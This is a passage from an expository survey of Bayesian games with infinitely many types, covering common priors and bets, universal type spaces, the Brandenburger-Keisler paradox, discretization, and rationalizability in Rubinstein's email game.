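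The bet on the chain refutes Aviad Heifetz's 2006 suggestion that common improper priors might be enough to prevent bets, since the players have a common improper prior and both accept. The suggestion was plausible because players on a chain without a common prior would still share the relative likelihoods given by the improper prior, so one might expect them to refuse to bet at the interim stage, just as they would ex ante.

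Hellman's article on countable spaces had already given a simpler counterexample, and it shows how much of the finite equivalence still holds with countably many states. If there is a common prior, there is no bet with bounded payments that every type expects to win. If there is not even a common improper prior, such a bet exists. If there is a common improper prior but no proper one, such a bet may or may not exist.

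Hellman's counterexample has states 0, 1, 2 and so on. One player, Anne, knows when the state is 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. The other, Ben, cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Each considers the two states in such a pair equally likely. Suppose Ben pays Anne 1 in state 0, −1.5 in state 1, 1.75 in state 2, −1.875 in state 3, and so on, where a negative amount means that Anne pays Ben. Both then expect to gain in every state, although every payment is smaller than 2 in size.

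A change in Anne's beliefs can rule out all such bets. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) adapts an example by Feinberg in which some of Anne's types assign probability 2/3 to the lower of their two states. These types occur at the pairs 1 and 2, 5 and 6, 13 and 14, and so on, with growing gaps between them. The weight of each state halves at each of these pairs, but twice as many states then have the new weight, so the total is still infinite and there is no common prior. Yet the payments in a bet would have to at least double at each of these pairs to keep Anne interested, so no bet with bounded payments can satisfy everyone.

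The payments have to be bounded because otherwise players can agree to bet even when they have a proper common prior. In another of Hellman's examples, state $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and every type that cannot distinguish two neighbouring states gives the lower one a probability of 2/3. Suppose Anne receives 1, −3, 7, −15 and so on in successive states. A type of Anne that considers states 2 and 3 possible expects (2/3) × (−3) + (1/3) × 7 = 1/3, and both players expect at least 1/3 in every state. The argument from averages fails because Anne's payment has no average under the prior. State $n$ contributes $(2^n - 1)/2^n$ with alternating signs, so the terms stay close to 1 and −1 and their sum does not converge.

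The finite equivalence holds unchanged in countable spaces if at least one player has finitely many types. It can also be restored by allowing more distributions to count as priors. *Charges and Bets*, by Hellman and Pintér, uses "charges", which have to add up correctly only over finitely many separate events, while ordinary probabilities must do so over countably many. A charge can be uniform on a countable list, with probability zero for each single state and 1/2 for the even-numbered ones. On any infinite space, using charges as priors gives an equivalence between common priors and the absence of bets. The equivalence cannot cover every bet with positive expected gains, because the endless chain has both a uniform charge as a common prior and a bet that both players accept. The expected gains in that bet approach zero far along the chain, so their average under the uniform charge is exactly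 zero.

### When components inherit the prior

Hellman and Levy determined when a common prior for the whole game carries over to its components, assuming that each type considers at most countably many states possible. If such a game has a common prior, almost every component has a common prior of its own exactly when the common knowledge relation is smooth outside a set of states with probability zero. The same condition guarantees a measurable equilibrium for all bounded payoffs.

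When the relation is smooth, each component has a measurable label, and conditioning the prior on that label gives a distribution concentrated on the component, even if the label has probability zero. The main step in the proof is to check that conditioning this distribution further on a player's information gives back the player's original beliefs. The game with the endless chains has no such labels, because passing through the four cells moves a point by an irrational step, like the steps around a circle that make a relation non-smooth.

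A second theorem covers bets. If the relation is smooth and there is a common prior, almost no component has a bounded bet that every type expects to win. For every non-smooth relation that can arise from the beliefs of finitely many players, there are beliefs with a common prior under which almost every component has such a bet. Hellman and Levy prove this by embedding the endless chain in the given relation and extending its bet to any additional players.

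### Is the ex ante stage a harmless fiction?

Harsanyi could treat the lottery over types as a fiction because it made no difference in finite games. Hellman and Levy describe this as the widely accepted view, but argue that examples like the endless chain challenge it. Someone who analysed that game ex ante would find a common prior and conclude that the players have no reason to bet, but in the situation the players are actually in, there is no common prior and there is a bet that both accept.

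Harsanyi's view holds in smooth games, except on components with a total probability of zero. In other games, we may learn very little about the players from a common prior on the whole space. The players are on one component, and if it has probability zero, we could change all the beliefs on it without affecting whether the prior fits the game as a whole. If a real lottery selected the component, this would hardly matter, because the lottery would almost never select one whose beliefs had been changed. But if the lottery is a fiction, we have no reason to assume that the players' component is typical.

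The bet is less of a practical threat than it may seem, because any fixed fee, however small, prevents it. Suppose each player must pay such a fee and the bet takes effect only if both accept. The expected gains halve with each step along the chain, so types far enough along will refuse. Their neighbours were hoping to win in exactly the states where these types refuse, so they refuse too, and the refusals spread back along the chain until nobody bets. With bounded payments, no bet on the chain can offer every type some fixed minimum gain. The example shows a gap between the ex ante and interim descriptions, but it doesn't give traders a way to make money.

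Hellman and Pintér go further in their 2025 article and question whether a shared distribution is the right way to express consistency. They use a stricter test, which Morris introduced for finite spaces. Beliefs fail it if there is a bet that at least one type expects to win and no type expects to lose. In a finite space, beliefs pass exactly when some common prior gives every type a positive probability. No distribution can do this with uncountably many types, so Hellman and Pintér define consistency by the absence of such bets. The game with the endless chains fails their test even though it has a common prior, because a bet can have payments on a single chain and none elsewhere.

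They also show that knowing the common prior is not enough to tell whether beliefs pass. They take a continuum of copies of the chain on which Anne and Ben bet, and assign probabilities only to sets of states that are countable or have a countable complement. The only possible common prior then gives every countable set probability zero. This is true both when Anne's types consider their two states equally likely and when some of them have the 2/3 beliefs from Feinberg's example. In the first case, Ben can pay Anne 1 in the even-numbered states of one copy and receive 1 in the odd-numbered ones. Anne wins for certain in state 0, and every other type expects to break even. In the second case, the payments would have to keep doubling, so no bounded bet works. The two games therefore have the same common prior, but only the second has consistent beliefs in this sense.

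Hellman and Pintér therefore prefer to speak of consistent beliefs rather than a common prior, and they treat the ex ante stage as something that may or may not be derivable from the players' beliefs. Their general definition compares the positions of the players' sets of possible priors, and they concede that it looks strange and has no intuitive interpretation.

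## Is there a complete list of possible types?

The probabilities in the type space determine a full belief hierarchy for each of Harsanyi's types. But he did not prove the converse, that every hierarchy a player could have belongs to some type. If some hierarchies belonged to no type, anyone who modelled players with types would unintentionally exclude them.

*Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (Mertens and Zamir, 1985) constructs what economists call the universal type space, which contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs over a given compact set of states of nature. *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1993) gives a more elementary construction. Containing every coherent hierarchy makes the space complete in one sense, but a list of types can be incomplete in others.

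### From two states of nature to a hierarchy

Suppose two firms don't know whether demand will be high or low, and this is the only fact of nature in doubt. Firm 1's first-order belief is the probability it gives to high demand, a number in the interval [0, 1], say 0.7.

Firm 1's second-order belief is a probability distribution over combinations of the true demand and firm 2's first-order belief, and so over the set {high, low} × [0, 1]. For example, firm 1 might be sure that firm 2 gives high demand a probability of either 0.9 or 0.2:

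| | Firm 2 believes 0.9 | Firm 2 believes 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Low demand | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Firm 1's distribution has to cover combinations of demand and firm 2's belief, because firm 1 may think that firm 2 knows something about demand. With the beliefs in the table, if firm 1 learned that firm 2 assigns probability 0.9 to high demand, it would raise its own probability from 0.7 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

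A third-order belief is a distribution over the true demand, firm 2's first-order belief and firm 2's second-order belief. To describe all the levels at once, write $S$ for the set of states of nature and $\Delta(X)$ for the set of probability distributions over a set $X$. With two players, let

$$Z_0 = S, \qquad Z_k = Z_{k-1} \times \Delta(Z_{k-1}) \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

A belief of order $k$ is a distribution $b_k$ over $Z_{k-1}$, and a hierarchy is an infinite list $(b_1, b_2, b_3, \dots)$.

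A hierarchy is coherent if each belief agrees with the one before it on everything that both cover. The top row of the table adds up to 0.7, firm 1's first-order belief, so these two levels are coherent. If firm 1 had the same table but a first-order belief of 0.5, it would give high demand two different probabilities, 0.7 and 0.5. In general, the distribution that $b_{k+1}$ implies for $Z_{k-1}$ must be $b_k$.

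### From hierarchies to types

Firm 2's action may depend on its whole hierarchy, so to compute an expected payoff, firm 1 needs one probability distribution over demand and firm 2's entire hierarchies. None of the beliefs on firm 1's list is such a distribution. But by Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a coherent list of beliefs of every finite order determines a single belief about nature and the other player's hierarchy. In coin tossing, for example, the probabilities for the first $n$ tosses, if they are consistent with one another for every $n$, also determine the probability of events that depend on infinitely many tosses, such as heads coming up infinitely often.

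Firm 1's beliefs could be coherent even if it suspects that firm 2's are not. Brandenburger and Dekel exclude this by requiring common knowledge of coherency, and Manea sets out the steps. We start with all coherent hierarchies and keep only those that give probability 1 to the other player's hierarchy being coherent. Of these, we keep only those that give probability 1 to the other player's hierarchy having passed the first step, and so on. Let $T$ be the set of hierarchies that remain after every step. Mertens and Zamir arrive at the same kind of space by admitting only coherent beliefs at each level, and they prove that one can always add another level to a hierarchy that is coherent up to some level.

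For two players, the main result is that

$$T \cong \Delta(S \times T).$$

The hierarchies in $T$ correspond one-to-one with the probability distributions over nature and the other player's hierarchies in $T$, and this correspondence is continuous in both directions. With more than two players, each distribution covers the types of all the others. Harsanyi stipulated that each type comes with a belief about nature and the others' types, but here that property follows from the hierarchies.

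The equation requires $T$ to have a member for every distribution over a set that includes $T$ itself. This would be impossible with subsets in place of distributions, since Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. Distributions avoid this problem on the spaces that arise from two states of nature. There, the probabilities of countably many sets determine a whole distribution, so there are only as many distributions as numbers in an interval.

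The entry game fits into this space, with the incumbent's toughness as the state of nature. Each of the game's four types has its own hierarchy. Together these hierarchies form a belief-closed set, meaning that each assigns probability 1 to the opponent's hierarchy being in the set, so the rest of the universal type space doesn't affect them.

### Uncountably many types

Even two states of nature produce uncountably many types. For every number $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a type that assigns probability $p$ to high demand, is certain that the other firm does too, is certain that the other firm is certain of this, and so on. These are among the simplest types in the space, because they involve no uncertainty about anyone else's beliefs.

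A modeller can still work with finitely many types, as in the entry game, but this assumes it is common knowledge that the players rule out all other hierarchies. Mertens and Zamir note that most belief-closed sets, like the whole space, are very large. They partly justify finite models by proving that for any closed belief-closed set, there is a finite one as close to it as one likes. Closeness here means similar beliefs, and players with similar beliefs may still behave differently.

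### Types with the same hierarchy

The universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs once, but other type spaces may contain several types with the same hierarchy. Mertens and Zamir call such types redundant, and their theorem on embedding type spaces in the universal one applies only to spaces without redundant types.

In the coordination game with a shared number, the players know the payoffs, so there is only one state of nature. Every type is certain of that state, certain that the other player is certain of it, and so on. All types therefore have the same hierarchy, and the universal type space has just one type for each player. Players who see the number can use it to decide whether they both go left or both go right, but in the universal type space they have no such signal. A list of all hierarchies thus omits something that could matter to an equilibrium, unless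 the modeller includes the shared number in the state of nature.

### Coherent hierarchies that belong to no type

Mertens and Zamir assumed that the set of states of nature is compact. Brandenburger and Dekel assumed that it has a notion of distance with certain regularity properties, which finite sets and the real numbers both satisfy. In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, Heifetz and Samet (1998) used no notion of closeness and specified only which sets of states can be assigned a probability. They proved that a universal type space still exists, but they had to construct it differently.

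They collected hierarchies from existing type spaces instead of building them from the bottom up. They described a type by all the statements true of it, such as "player 1 gives probability at least 0.7 to high demand" or "player 2 gives probability at least 0.4 to the first statement being true". The universal type space consists of all descriptions that fit some type in some type space. To give each description a belief about the other players' descriptions, they used the belief of any type that it fits. The choice of type makes no difference, because the statements determine the probabilities.

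This method avoids the extension theorem, and *Coherent beliefs are not always types* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) showed that it had to. Without assumptions about closeness, a coherent hierarchy may have no belief about whole hierarchies that agrees with all its levels, in which case no type in any type space has that hierarchy.

Their proof starts from an example by Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen. The example uses sets of numbers $A_0, A_1, A_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1, each contained in the one before, with no number that belongs to all of them. The sets are so scattered that every measurable set containing one of them has length 1. One can then draw a number "uniformly" from any $A_n$ and write it down $n+1$ times. The resulting distributions over lists of different lengths agree with one another. A distribution over infinite lists that agreed with all of them would have to produce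 a single number, repeated forever, that belongs to every $A_n$. Since no such number exists, neither does the distribution.

Heifetz and Samet use chains of certainty to turn lists into hierarchies. They encode a list of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ by making $s_0$ the true state, player 1 certain that the state is $s_1$, player 1 certain that player 2 is certain that it is $s_2$, and so on. With a suitable set of states, player 2 can have coherent beliefs about every finite part of such a chain but no belief about the whole chain.

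So in general, the universal type space is only part of the set of coherent hierarchies. One can find it by removing the hierarchies that do not extend to a belief about whole hierarchies, then those that give positive probability to the removed ones, and so on, possibly beyond all finite steps. This hardly affects applied work, where states of nature are nearly always finite in number or described by real numbers.

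Replacing probability with knowledge causes a more serious failure. Heifetz and Samet report that there is no universal space for knowledge. Someone can consistently know that a whole number has been chosen without knowing, for any $n$, that it is at most $n$. But someone who assigns probability 1 to a whole number having been chosen must assign probabilities approaching 1 to "at most $n$" as $n$ grows. Probabilities of simpler events therefore restrict the probability of their limit in a way that knowledge does not.

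### A belief that Ann cannot have

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), Brandenburger and Keisler found a contradiction in a sentence about two players: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." They define an assumption as a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the player's other beliefs.

Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong, because this leads to a contradiction. If she believes that his assumption is wrong, then he is right about her, as she sees it, so she does not believe that his assumption is wrong. If she does not believe that it is wrong, then he is mistaken about her, as she sees it, so she does believe that it is wrong.

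The formal proof does not use the word "wrong". In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible, and in each of his states, Bob considers some of Ann's possible. A player believes a set if it contains every state they consider possible, and assumes the set if it contains exactly those states. Let $D$ be the set of Ann's states $x$ such that, in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in $x$, Bob rules out $x$. Suppose that in state $x_0$ Ann believes that Bob assumes $D$.

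- If $x_0$ is in $D$, every state of Bob that Ann considers possible rules out $x_0$. But in each of them Bob considers all of $D$ possible, including $x_0$.
- If $x_0$ is not in $D$, Ann considers possible some state of Bob that does not rule out $x_0$. But in that state Bob considers only members of $D$ possible, so $x_0$ would be in $D$.

The argument resembles Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that no model of this kind is complete for its own first-order language, which has "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some" as well as the relations in the model. Some statement about one player is true in some state, but the other player does not assume it in any state. They take this to mean that players who can reason with the same tools as the analyst can think about statements that they cannot assume.

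Such a statement may even be true. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares the case with G. E. Moore's sentence "p is true but I do not believe p". Proving that nobody can believe Moore's sentence requires assuming that people who believe something also believe that they believe it. The result about Ann needs only the weaker assumption that her beliefs are consistent.

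The universal type space avoids the contradiction because it does not require players to be able to assume every set that the language can describe. Its types are probability distributions, and the closest thing to a type's assumption is the smallest closed set to which it gives probability 1, so this set can never be one that is not closed. Brandenburger and Keisler likewise construct models in which players can assume every nonempty compact set of the other player's states. In these models $D$ is not compact, so players need not be able to assume it.

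Their models are complete for statements built with "and", "or", "all", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but not for statements with "not". *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) proves that if, for every describable property, Ann could believe that Bob assumes she has it, then every operation on statements would leave the truth value of some statement unchanged. Negation always changes the truth value, which is why the language excludes it. Negation can be allowed if players only need to be able to believe every possible statement, rather than assume it.

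### Common belief in rationality and the axioms of set theory

Players can also have hierarchies of beliefs about what their opponents will do, with strategies in place of states of nature. Game theorists use these to justify the idea that rational players avoid certain strategies. One approach repeatedly removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the opponent's remaining strategies. Strategies that are never removed are called rationalizable. Another approach justifies a strategy by finding a type for which it is a best reply. This type must also be certain that the opponent is rational, certain that the opponent is certain of this, and so on.

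The two approaches select the same strategies in finite games and in games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) examines how far this agreement extends. To find a type that justifies each rationalizable strategy, one must choose a supporting belief for each strategy so that the map from strategies to beliefs is measurable. The same kind of difficulty prevented an equilibrium in the sequence game.

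Zoble proves that the approaches agree for many games with discontinuous payoffs but cannot agree for all games with bounded payoffs unless every set of real numbers is measurable. The axiom of choice implies that some sets are not, so in standard set theory some game has a rationalizable strategy that no type justifies. If we also assume the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, there is an example even among games whose best-reply relations are measurable. Without the full axiom of choice, the approaches can agree in every such game, provided it is consistent to assume that an inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number, exists. The universal type space therefore does not guarantee a type for every line of reasoning that seems rational at each step.

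### Equilibria that do not extend

Heifetz and Samet wrote in 1998 that a universal type space in principle lets one model a game with types "without any loss of generality". This is true of the players' beliefs, but *The Context of the Game* shows that it is not true of their equilibria.

Suppose the players all know that certain hierarchies cannot occur, but an analyst does not know this and uses the universal type space. The players' type space is then a belief-closed part of the analyst's. Any equilibrium of the analyst's game gives an equilibrium of the players' game, because the players' types assign probability zero to all types outside their own space. Friedenberg and Meier prove that the reverse, which they call the extension property, can fail. The players' game can have an equilibrium that cannot be extended to an equilibrium of the analyst's game, whatever strategies the remaining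 types use.

The sequence game, which has no measurable equilibrium, is an example. Each of its types is certain of the state of nature, certain of what the other player is certain of, and so on, and different sequences give different hierarchies. The universal type space over the states +1 and −1 therefore contains the sequence game. A measurable equilibrium on the universal type space would include one for the sequence game, so the universal type space has none either. Now suppose the players have common knowledge that the state is +1, so each wants to match the other. Both playing L is then an equilibrium, but the analyst, who includes all hierarchies, would miss it because the larger game has no measurable equilibrium.

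According to Friedenberg and Meier, the extension can fail even if the analyst's game has an equilibrium. In that case, the best strategies of some added types must depend on what the players' types do. Otherwise, one could extend any equilibrium of the smaller game by giving the added types their strategies from the equilibrium of the analyst's game.

Adding types is harmless if there are countably many of them, each player has finitely many actions and payoffs are bounded. One can hold the original types' strategies fixed and apply the existence proof for countably many types to the rest. But the universal type space usually adds uncountably many types. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour therefore has to ask which hierarchies the players themselves rule out, rather than including them all to be safe.

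### Which states of nature to include

All these constructions start with a set $S$ of states of nature that the modeler has already chosen. Under the usual assumptions, the universal type space covers every coherent belief about $S$, but it does not show how to choose $S$.

Mertens and Zamir suggest making $S$ large enough to include every possible payoff function, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The entry game has four outcomes, so a list of both firms' payoffs has eight numbers, and $S$ would be the set of all such lists. The universal type space over this set allows for any uncertainty about payoffs and, by Harsanyi's argument, for uncertainty about which of the listed actions are available.

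But someone still has to list the four outcomes. Suppose the incumbent could also buy the entrant's only supplier, and neither the entrant nor the modeller has thought of this. No type in the space assigns this action any probability, not even zero, because no state of nature includes it. Once somebody thinks of it, the modeller has to enlarge $S$ and construct a new universal type space.

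## Can a finite set of types stand in for an infinite one?

The universal type space is far too large to compute with, so modellers often make the set of types finite. They round costs or valuations to a grid, and they ignore everything after the first few levels of a belief hierarchy. When the actions are finite too, Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that the resulting game has an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be the wrong answer for the original game.

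### Finer and finer grids

A grid works well for the first-price auction. When two bidders' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each bids half their value. Suppose instead that the possible values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, all equally likely. As in the auction with only two values, bidders have to randomize, but only over a narrow range. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids between 0.35 and 0.40. Bidding 0.35 beats a rival with any of the eight lower values and gives an average profit of 8/11 × 0.45, or about 0.33. Bidding 0.40 also beats a rival with the same value and gives the same average profit, 9/11 × 0.40. On a grid with steps of size $s$, a bidder with value $v$ randomizes between $(v-s)/2$ and $v/2$, so the range shrinks to the single bid $v/2$ as the grid gets finer.

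*The effect of competition in contests* (2024) proves a similar result for contests, in which people compete for prizes by exerting effort. With finitely many types, each type randomizes over an interval of effort levels. As the types approach a continuum, each interval shrinks to the effort that type would choose in the continuous game.

A more general theorem comes from Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization*. Their games have two players, finitely many actions and types between 0 and 1. If payoffs vary continuously with the types and the prior has a continuous density, there is a sequence of games with finitely many types whose equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the continuous game. To prove this, they describe a strategy by one function for each action $x$,

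$$F^x(\theta) = \int_0^{\theta} \sigma(x \mid s)\, ds,$$

where $\sigma(x \mid s)$ is the probability that type $s$ chooses $x$. The function measures how much of the interval up to $\theta$ the player devotes to $x$. Such functions never decrease and stay between 0 and 1, so by a theorem of Eduard Helly, any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges at every $\theta$. Expected payoffs converge too, because payoffs multiplied by the density change little between neighbouring types. The method also produces epsilon-equilibria of the continuous game, in the ex ante sense.

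Players who learn by trial and error may not find the equilibrium, even on a fine grid. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, 2026) studies bidders who repeatedly adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their payoff. Standard learning theory guarantees only that their play approaches the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria, which can remain large however fine the grid is. Bürgermeister defines a smaller set that accounts for how these bidders adjust. In many cases, this smaller set shrinks to the continuous auction's only equilibrium.

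If the continuous game has no equilibrium, its finite grids still have one, so a single calculation cannot reveal the problem. Each type in the sequence game is an infinite list of +1s and −1s, and it wants to match or mismatch the next type's action. Suppose we keep only the first $n$ entries and make L the best action for the type at the end of the chain. The finite game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which a type plays L if its entries include an even number of −1s and M otherwise. However many entries we keep, adding one more makes half the types switch actions, namely those whose new entry is −1. Averaged over similar types, behaviour approaches an even mix of L and M, but this is not an equilibrium, because a type that wants to mismatch gets 5.5 from M and only 5 from L against an even mix. A modeller can detect the problem only by refining the grid and seeing that the equilibrium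 keeps changing.

### Correlation in the limit

Equilibria can also converge to something that is not an equilibrium, even though the continuous game has one. Carbonell-Nicolau (2021), in *Equilibria in infinite games of incomplete information*, illustrates this with Milgrom and Weber's version of the coordination game with a shared number. If both players choose A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

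As before, the players can always match by alternating between A and B on smaller and smaller pieces of the interval. Each such pattern is an equilibrium, but as the pieces shrink, each player's strategy converges to a coin toss independent of the other player's. Independent tosses would give each player 0.75, and player 1 could get 1 by always choosing A, so this limit is not an equilibrium.

If we instead follow the two players' actions together, they still match in the limit. Whatever the shared number is, both players choose A with probability 1/2 and otherwise both choose B. No pair of strategies can produce this, because players who randomize separately sometimes choose differently. Along the sequence, the players coordinated by using ever finer details of the number. Those details disappear from the strategies in the limit, but the correlation remains, as if someone had tossed one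 coin and told both players the result.

A communication equilibrium allows for such a person. A mediator asks all players for their types and then privately recommends an action to each, using a lottery that may depend on the reports. The plan is a communication equilibrium if no player can gain by lying about their type, by disobeying the recommendation, or by doing both. Let $\mu(a \mid t)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the actions $a$ after the reports $t$. With finitely many types, the condition is that for every type $t_i$, every possible report $r_i$ and every rule $\delta$ for replacing recommended actions with others,

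$$\sum_{t_{-i},\,a} p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\,\mu(a \mid t_i, t_{-i})\,u_i(t, a) \;\ge\; \sum_{t_{-i},\,a} p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\,\mu(a \mid r_i, t_{-i})\,u_i\big(t, \delta(a_i), a_{-i}\big).$$

Another of Carbonell-Nicolau's examples shows why the definition has to cover lying as well as disobedience. Player 1 gets 2 for matching player 2's action and 1 otherwise, while player 2 always gets 1. The mediator tosses a coin to choose player 2's action. If player 1 reports type 0, the mediator recommends the same action to player 1, but if player 1 reports type 1, the mediator always recommends A. When player 1 is type 1 and reports it honestly, they match half the time, earn 1.5 on average, and cannot do better by disobeying. But by claiming to be type 0, they would always match and earn 2.

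Carbonell-Nicolau approximates a game by letting each player choose from a finite list of strategies. The lists grow until they contain a strategy close to any continuous one. If the equilibria of these finite games converge, their limit is a communication equilibrium, provided that payoffs are continuous in actions and the sets of types and actions are compact. Convergence must also hold for the outcomes that would result if one player misreported their type. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibria converge, and it is an open question whether every game of this kind has a communication equilibrium.

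Huang and Zhu avoid the problem by assuming a density, which rules out games in which both players see the same number. In games with such shared signals, equilibria computed on finer and finer grids may approximate behaviour that requires a mediator.

### The email game

Cutting off a belief hierarchy can change the predicted behaviour even more. The standard example is Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game, given here with payoffs from *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007). Two firms decide whether to invest. A firm that invests gets $\theta$ if the other firm also invests and $\theta - 1$ if it invests alone, while a firm that stays out gets 0. Demand is equally likely to be high, with $\theta = 0.4$, or low, with $\theta = -0.4$. If the firms had common knowledge that demand was high, both investing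 would be an equilibrium, and so would both staying out.

Only firm 1 observes demand. If demand is high, firm 1's computer automatically emails firm 2. Firm 2's computer confirms receipt, firm 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 probability of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. The firms then decide, each knowing only how many messages its own computer has sent and received.

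Consider a firm whose last message got no reply. Either that message failed to arrive, which has probability 0.1, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The firm therefore believes that its own message was lost with probability

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.09} = \frac{1}{1.9} \approx 0.53.$$

We go through the types in order. The last column gives the most a firm can expect from investing, given that the types in the rows above stay out.

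| Firm | What it has seen | What it believes | Payoff from investing, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low demand | Demand is low | −0.40 |
| 2 | No message | Demand is low with probability 0.91, and then firm 1 stays out | −1.24 |
| 1 | High demand, no reply to its message | Firm 2 received nothing with probability 0.53, and then stays out | −0.13 |
| 2 | One message, no reply to its confirmation | Firm 1 received no confirmation with probability 0.53, and then stays out | −0.13 |

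The −0.13 comes from 0.47 × 0.4 − 0.53 × 0.6. The same calculation applies to every later type, because each gives probability 0.53 to facing the type just before its own, which stays out. So neither firm ever invests, even after a thousand confirmations. More reliable messages do not help. If messages fail with probability $\lambda$, a firm that gets no reply assigns probability $1/(2-\lambda)$ to its own message having been lost. This is always more than one half, so the firm is less than 50% sure that the other will invest, and it would need to be at least 60% sure to invest itself.

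A firm that has sent or received a total of $k$ messages knows that demand is high, knows that the other firm knows this, and so on for $k$ levels. After a long exchange, the first hundred levels of its beliefs are the same as they would be under common knowledge. Yet in equilibrium a firm can invest when high demand is common knowledge, but not after an exchange of emails, however long.

The firms could coordinate if firm 2's computer never replied. Firm 1 would then invest when demand was high, expecting a payoff of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3, and firm 2 would invest if it received the message. A modeller who limits the number of messages to keep the set of types finite therefore makes investment possible again. With a limit of 20, the firms can both invest only if all 20 messages arrive, which has probability 0.12 when demand is high. With a limit of 100, the probability is below 0.0001.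 Ex ante, a high limit is almost equivalent to no limit, but it allows two firms that have exchanged all the permitted messages to invest, which they could not do without a limit.

### Interim correlated rationalizability

In the email game, we ruled out investing for one type after another. Interim correlated rationalizability applies this procedure to any Bayesian game. Every type starts with all its actions, so $S_i^0[t_i] = A_i$. In round $k$, an action stays in $S_i^k[t_i]$ if it is a best reply to some belief about the state of nature, the other players' types and their actions that satisfies two conditions. It must agree with type $t_i$'s own belief about nature and the other types, and it must give probability 1 to actions that survived the previous round:

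$$\pi\big(a_{-i} \in S_{-i}^{k-1}[t_{-i}]\big) = 1.$$

The actions that survive every round are the rationalizable ones. They include every action that a type could play in a Bayesian equilibrium, and often others.

The procedure is "interim" because it considers each type separately, and "correlated" because a player may believe that the others' actions vary with the state of nature in ways that their types do not explain. As a result, types with the same belief hierarchy have the same rationalizable actions, though their equilibrium actions may differ. For example, a shared number can help players reach an equilibrium, but it does not change which actions are rationalizable.

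Weinstein and Yildiz also recall that the first $k$ levels of beliefs determine exactly which actions survive $k$ rounds of elimination, which shows when it is safe to cut off a hierarchy. In the entry game from the beginning, each type of incumbent has an action that is best whatever the entrant does, so all the incumbent's other actions disappear in round 1. The entrant's choice follows in round 2, so beliefs beyond the second level don't matter. The email game has no such limit, because investing disappears in round $k+1$ for a firm that has sent or received $k$ messages.

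### Making any rationalizable action the only one

In the email game, a remote possibility of low demand was enough to rule out investing. Weinstein and Yildiz show that one can also rule out not investing. They replace low demand with a boom, in which $\theta = 1.2$ and investing is best whatever the other firm does. They also let messages fail half the time, so a firm that gets no reply gives probability 2/3 to facing the previous type. Firm 1 invests in a boom. Firm 2 invests if it hears nothing, because it gives probability 2/3 to a boom. The next type of firm 1 then expects at least 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.07, from investing. The same reasoning applies to every later type, so all types invest. With the earlier loss rate of 0.1, the argument would fail, because a firm would give the previous type a probability of about 0.53, which is too low to make investing worthwhile.

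After $k$ messages, the firms' first $k$ levels of beliefs are the same in both versions, yet investing is the only rationalizable action in one version and staying out is the only one in the other. Weinstein and Yildiz prove a general version of this result. If an action is rationalizable for a type from a finite type space, then there are types with beliefs as close to that type's as one likes, up to any chosen level, for which it is the only rationalizable action. These types can come from finite type spaces with a common prior.

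The theorem requires a richness condition: for every action of every player, some state of nature must make that action strictly best whatever the others do. A type that is certain of such a state has only one rationalizable action. Suppose an action $a$ of firm 1 is the only best reply to some belief about demand and firm 2's action. We construct a new type of firm 1 with the same first-order belief, which is its belief about demand. Wherever the old belief had firm 2 playing some action $b$, the new type expects to face a type of firm 2 that is certain of a state where $b$ is strictly best. For the new type, only $a$ survives two rounds of elimination. Repeating the construction leaves more and more levels of beliefs unchanged. If $a$ is only tied for best, a slight change in beliefs first breaks the tie.

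If types count as close when their beliefs are similar at each level, the set of types with a single rationalizable action is open and dense. Every type has such a type close to it, and that type's rationalizable action stays the same under small enough further changes. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that this does not imply that types with several rationalizable actions are improbable.

This is a problem for refinements, which are rules for choosing among rationalizable outcomes. For example, one might predict that two firms with common knowledge of high demand will invest, because that equilibrium is best for both. But the data on their beliefs, however many levels it covers, also fits a type whose only rationalizable action is to stay out. A prediction that they will stay out has the same problem. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction is robust to such small errors about beliefs only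 if it holds for all rationalizable strategies, in which case the refinement was unnecessary.

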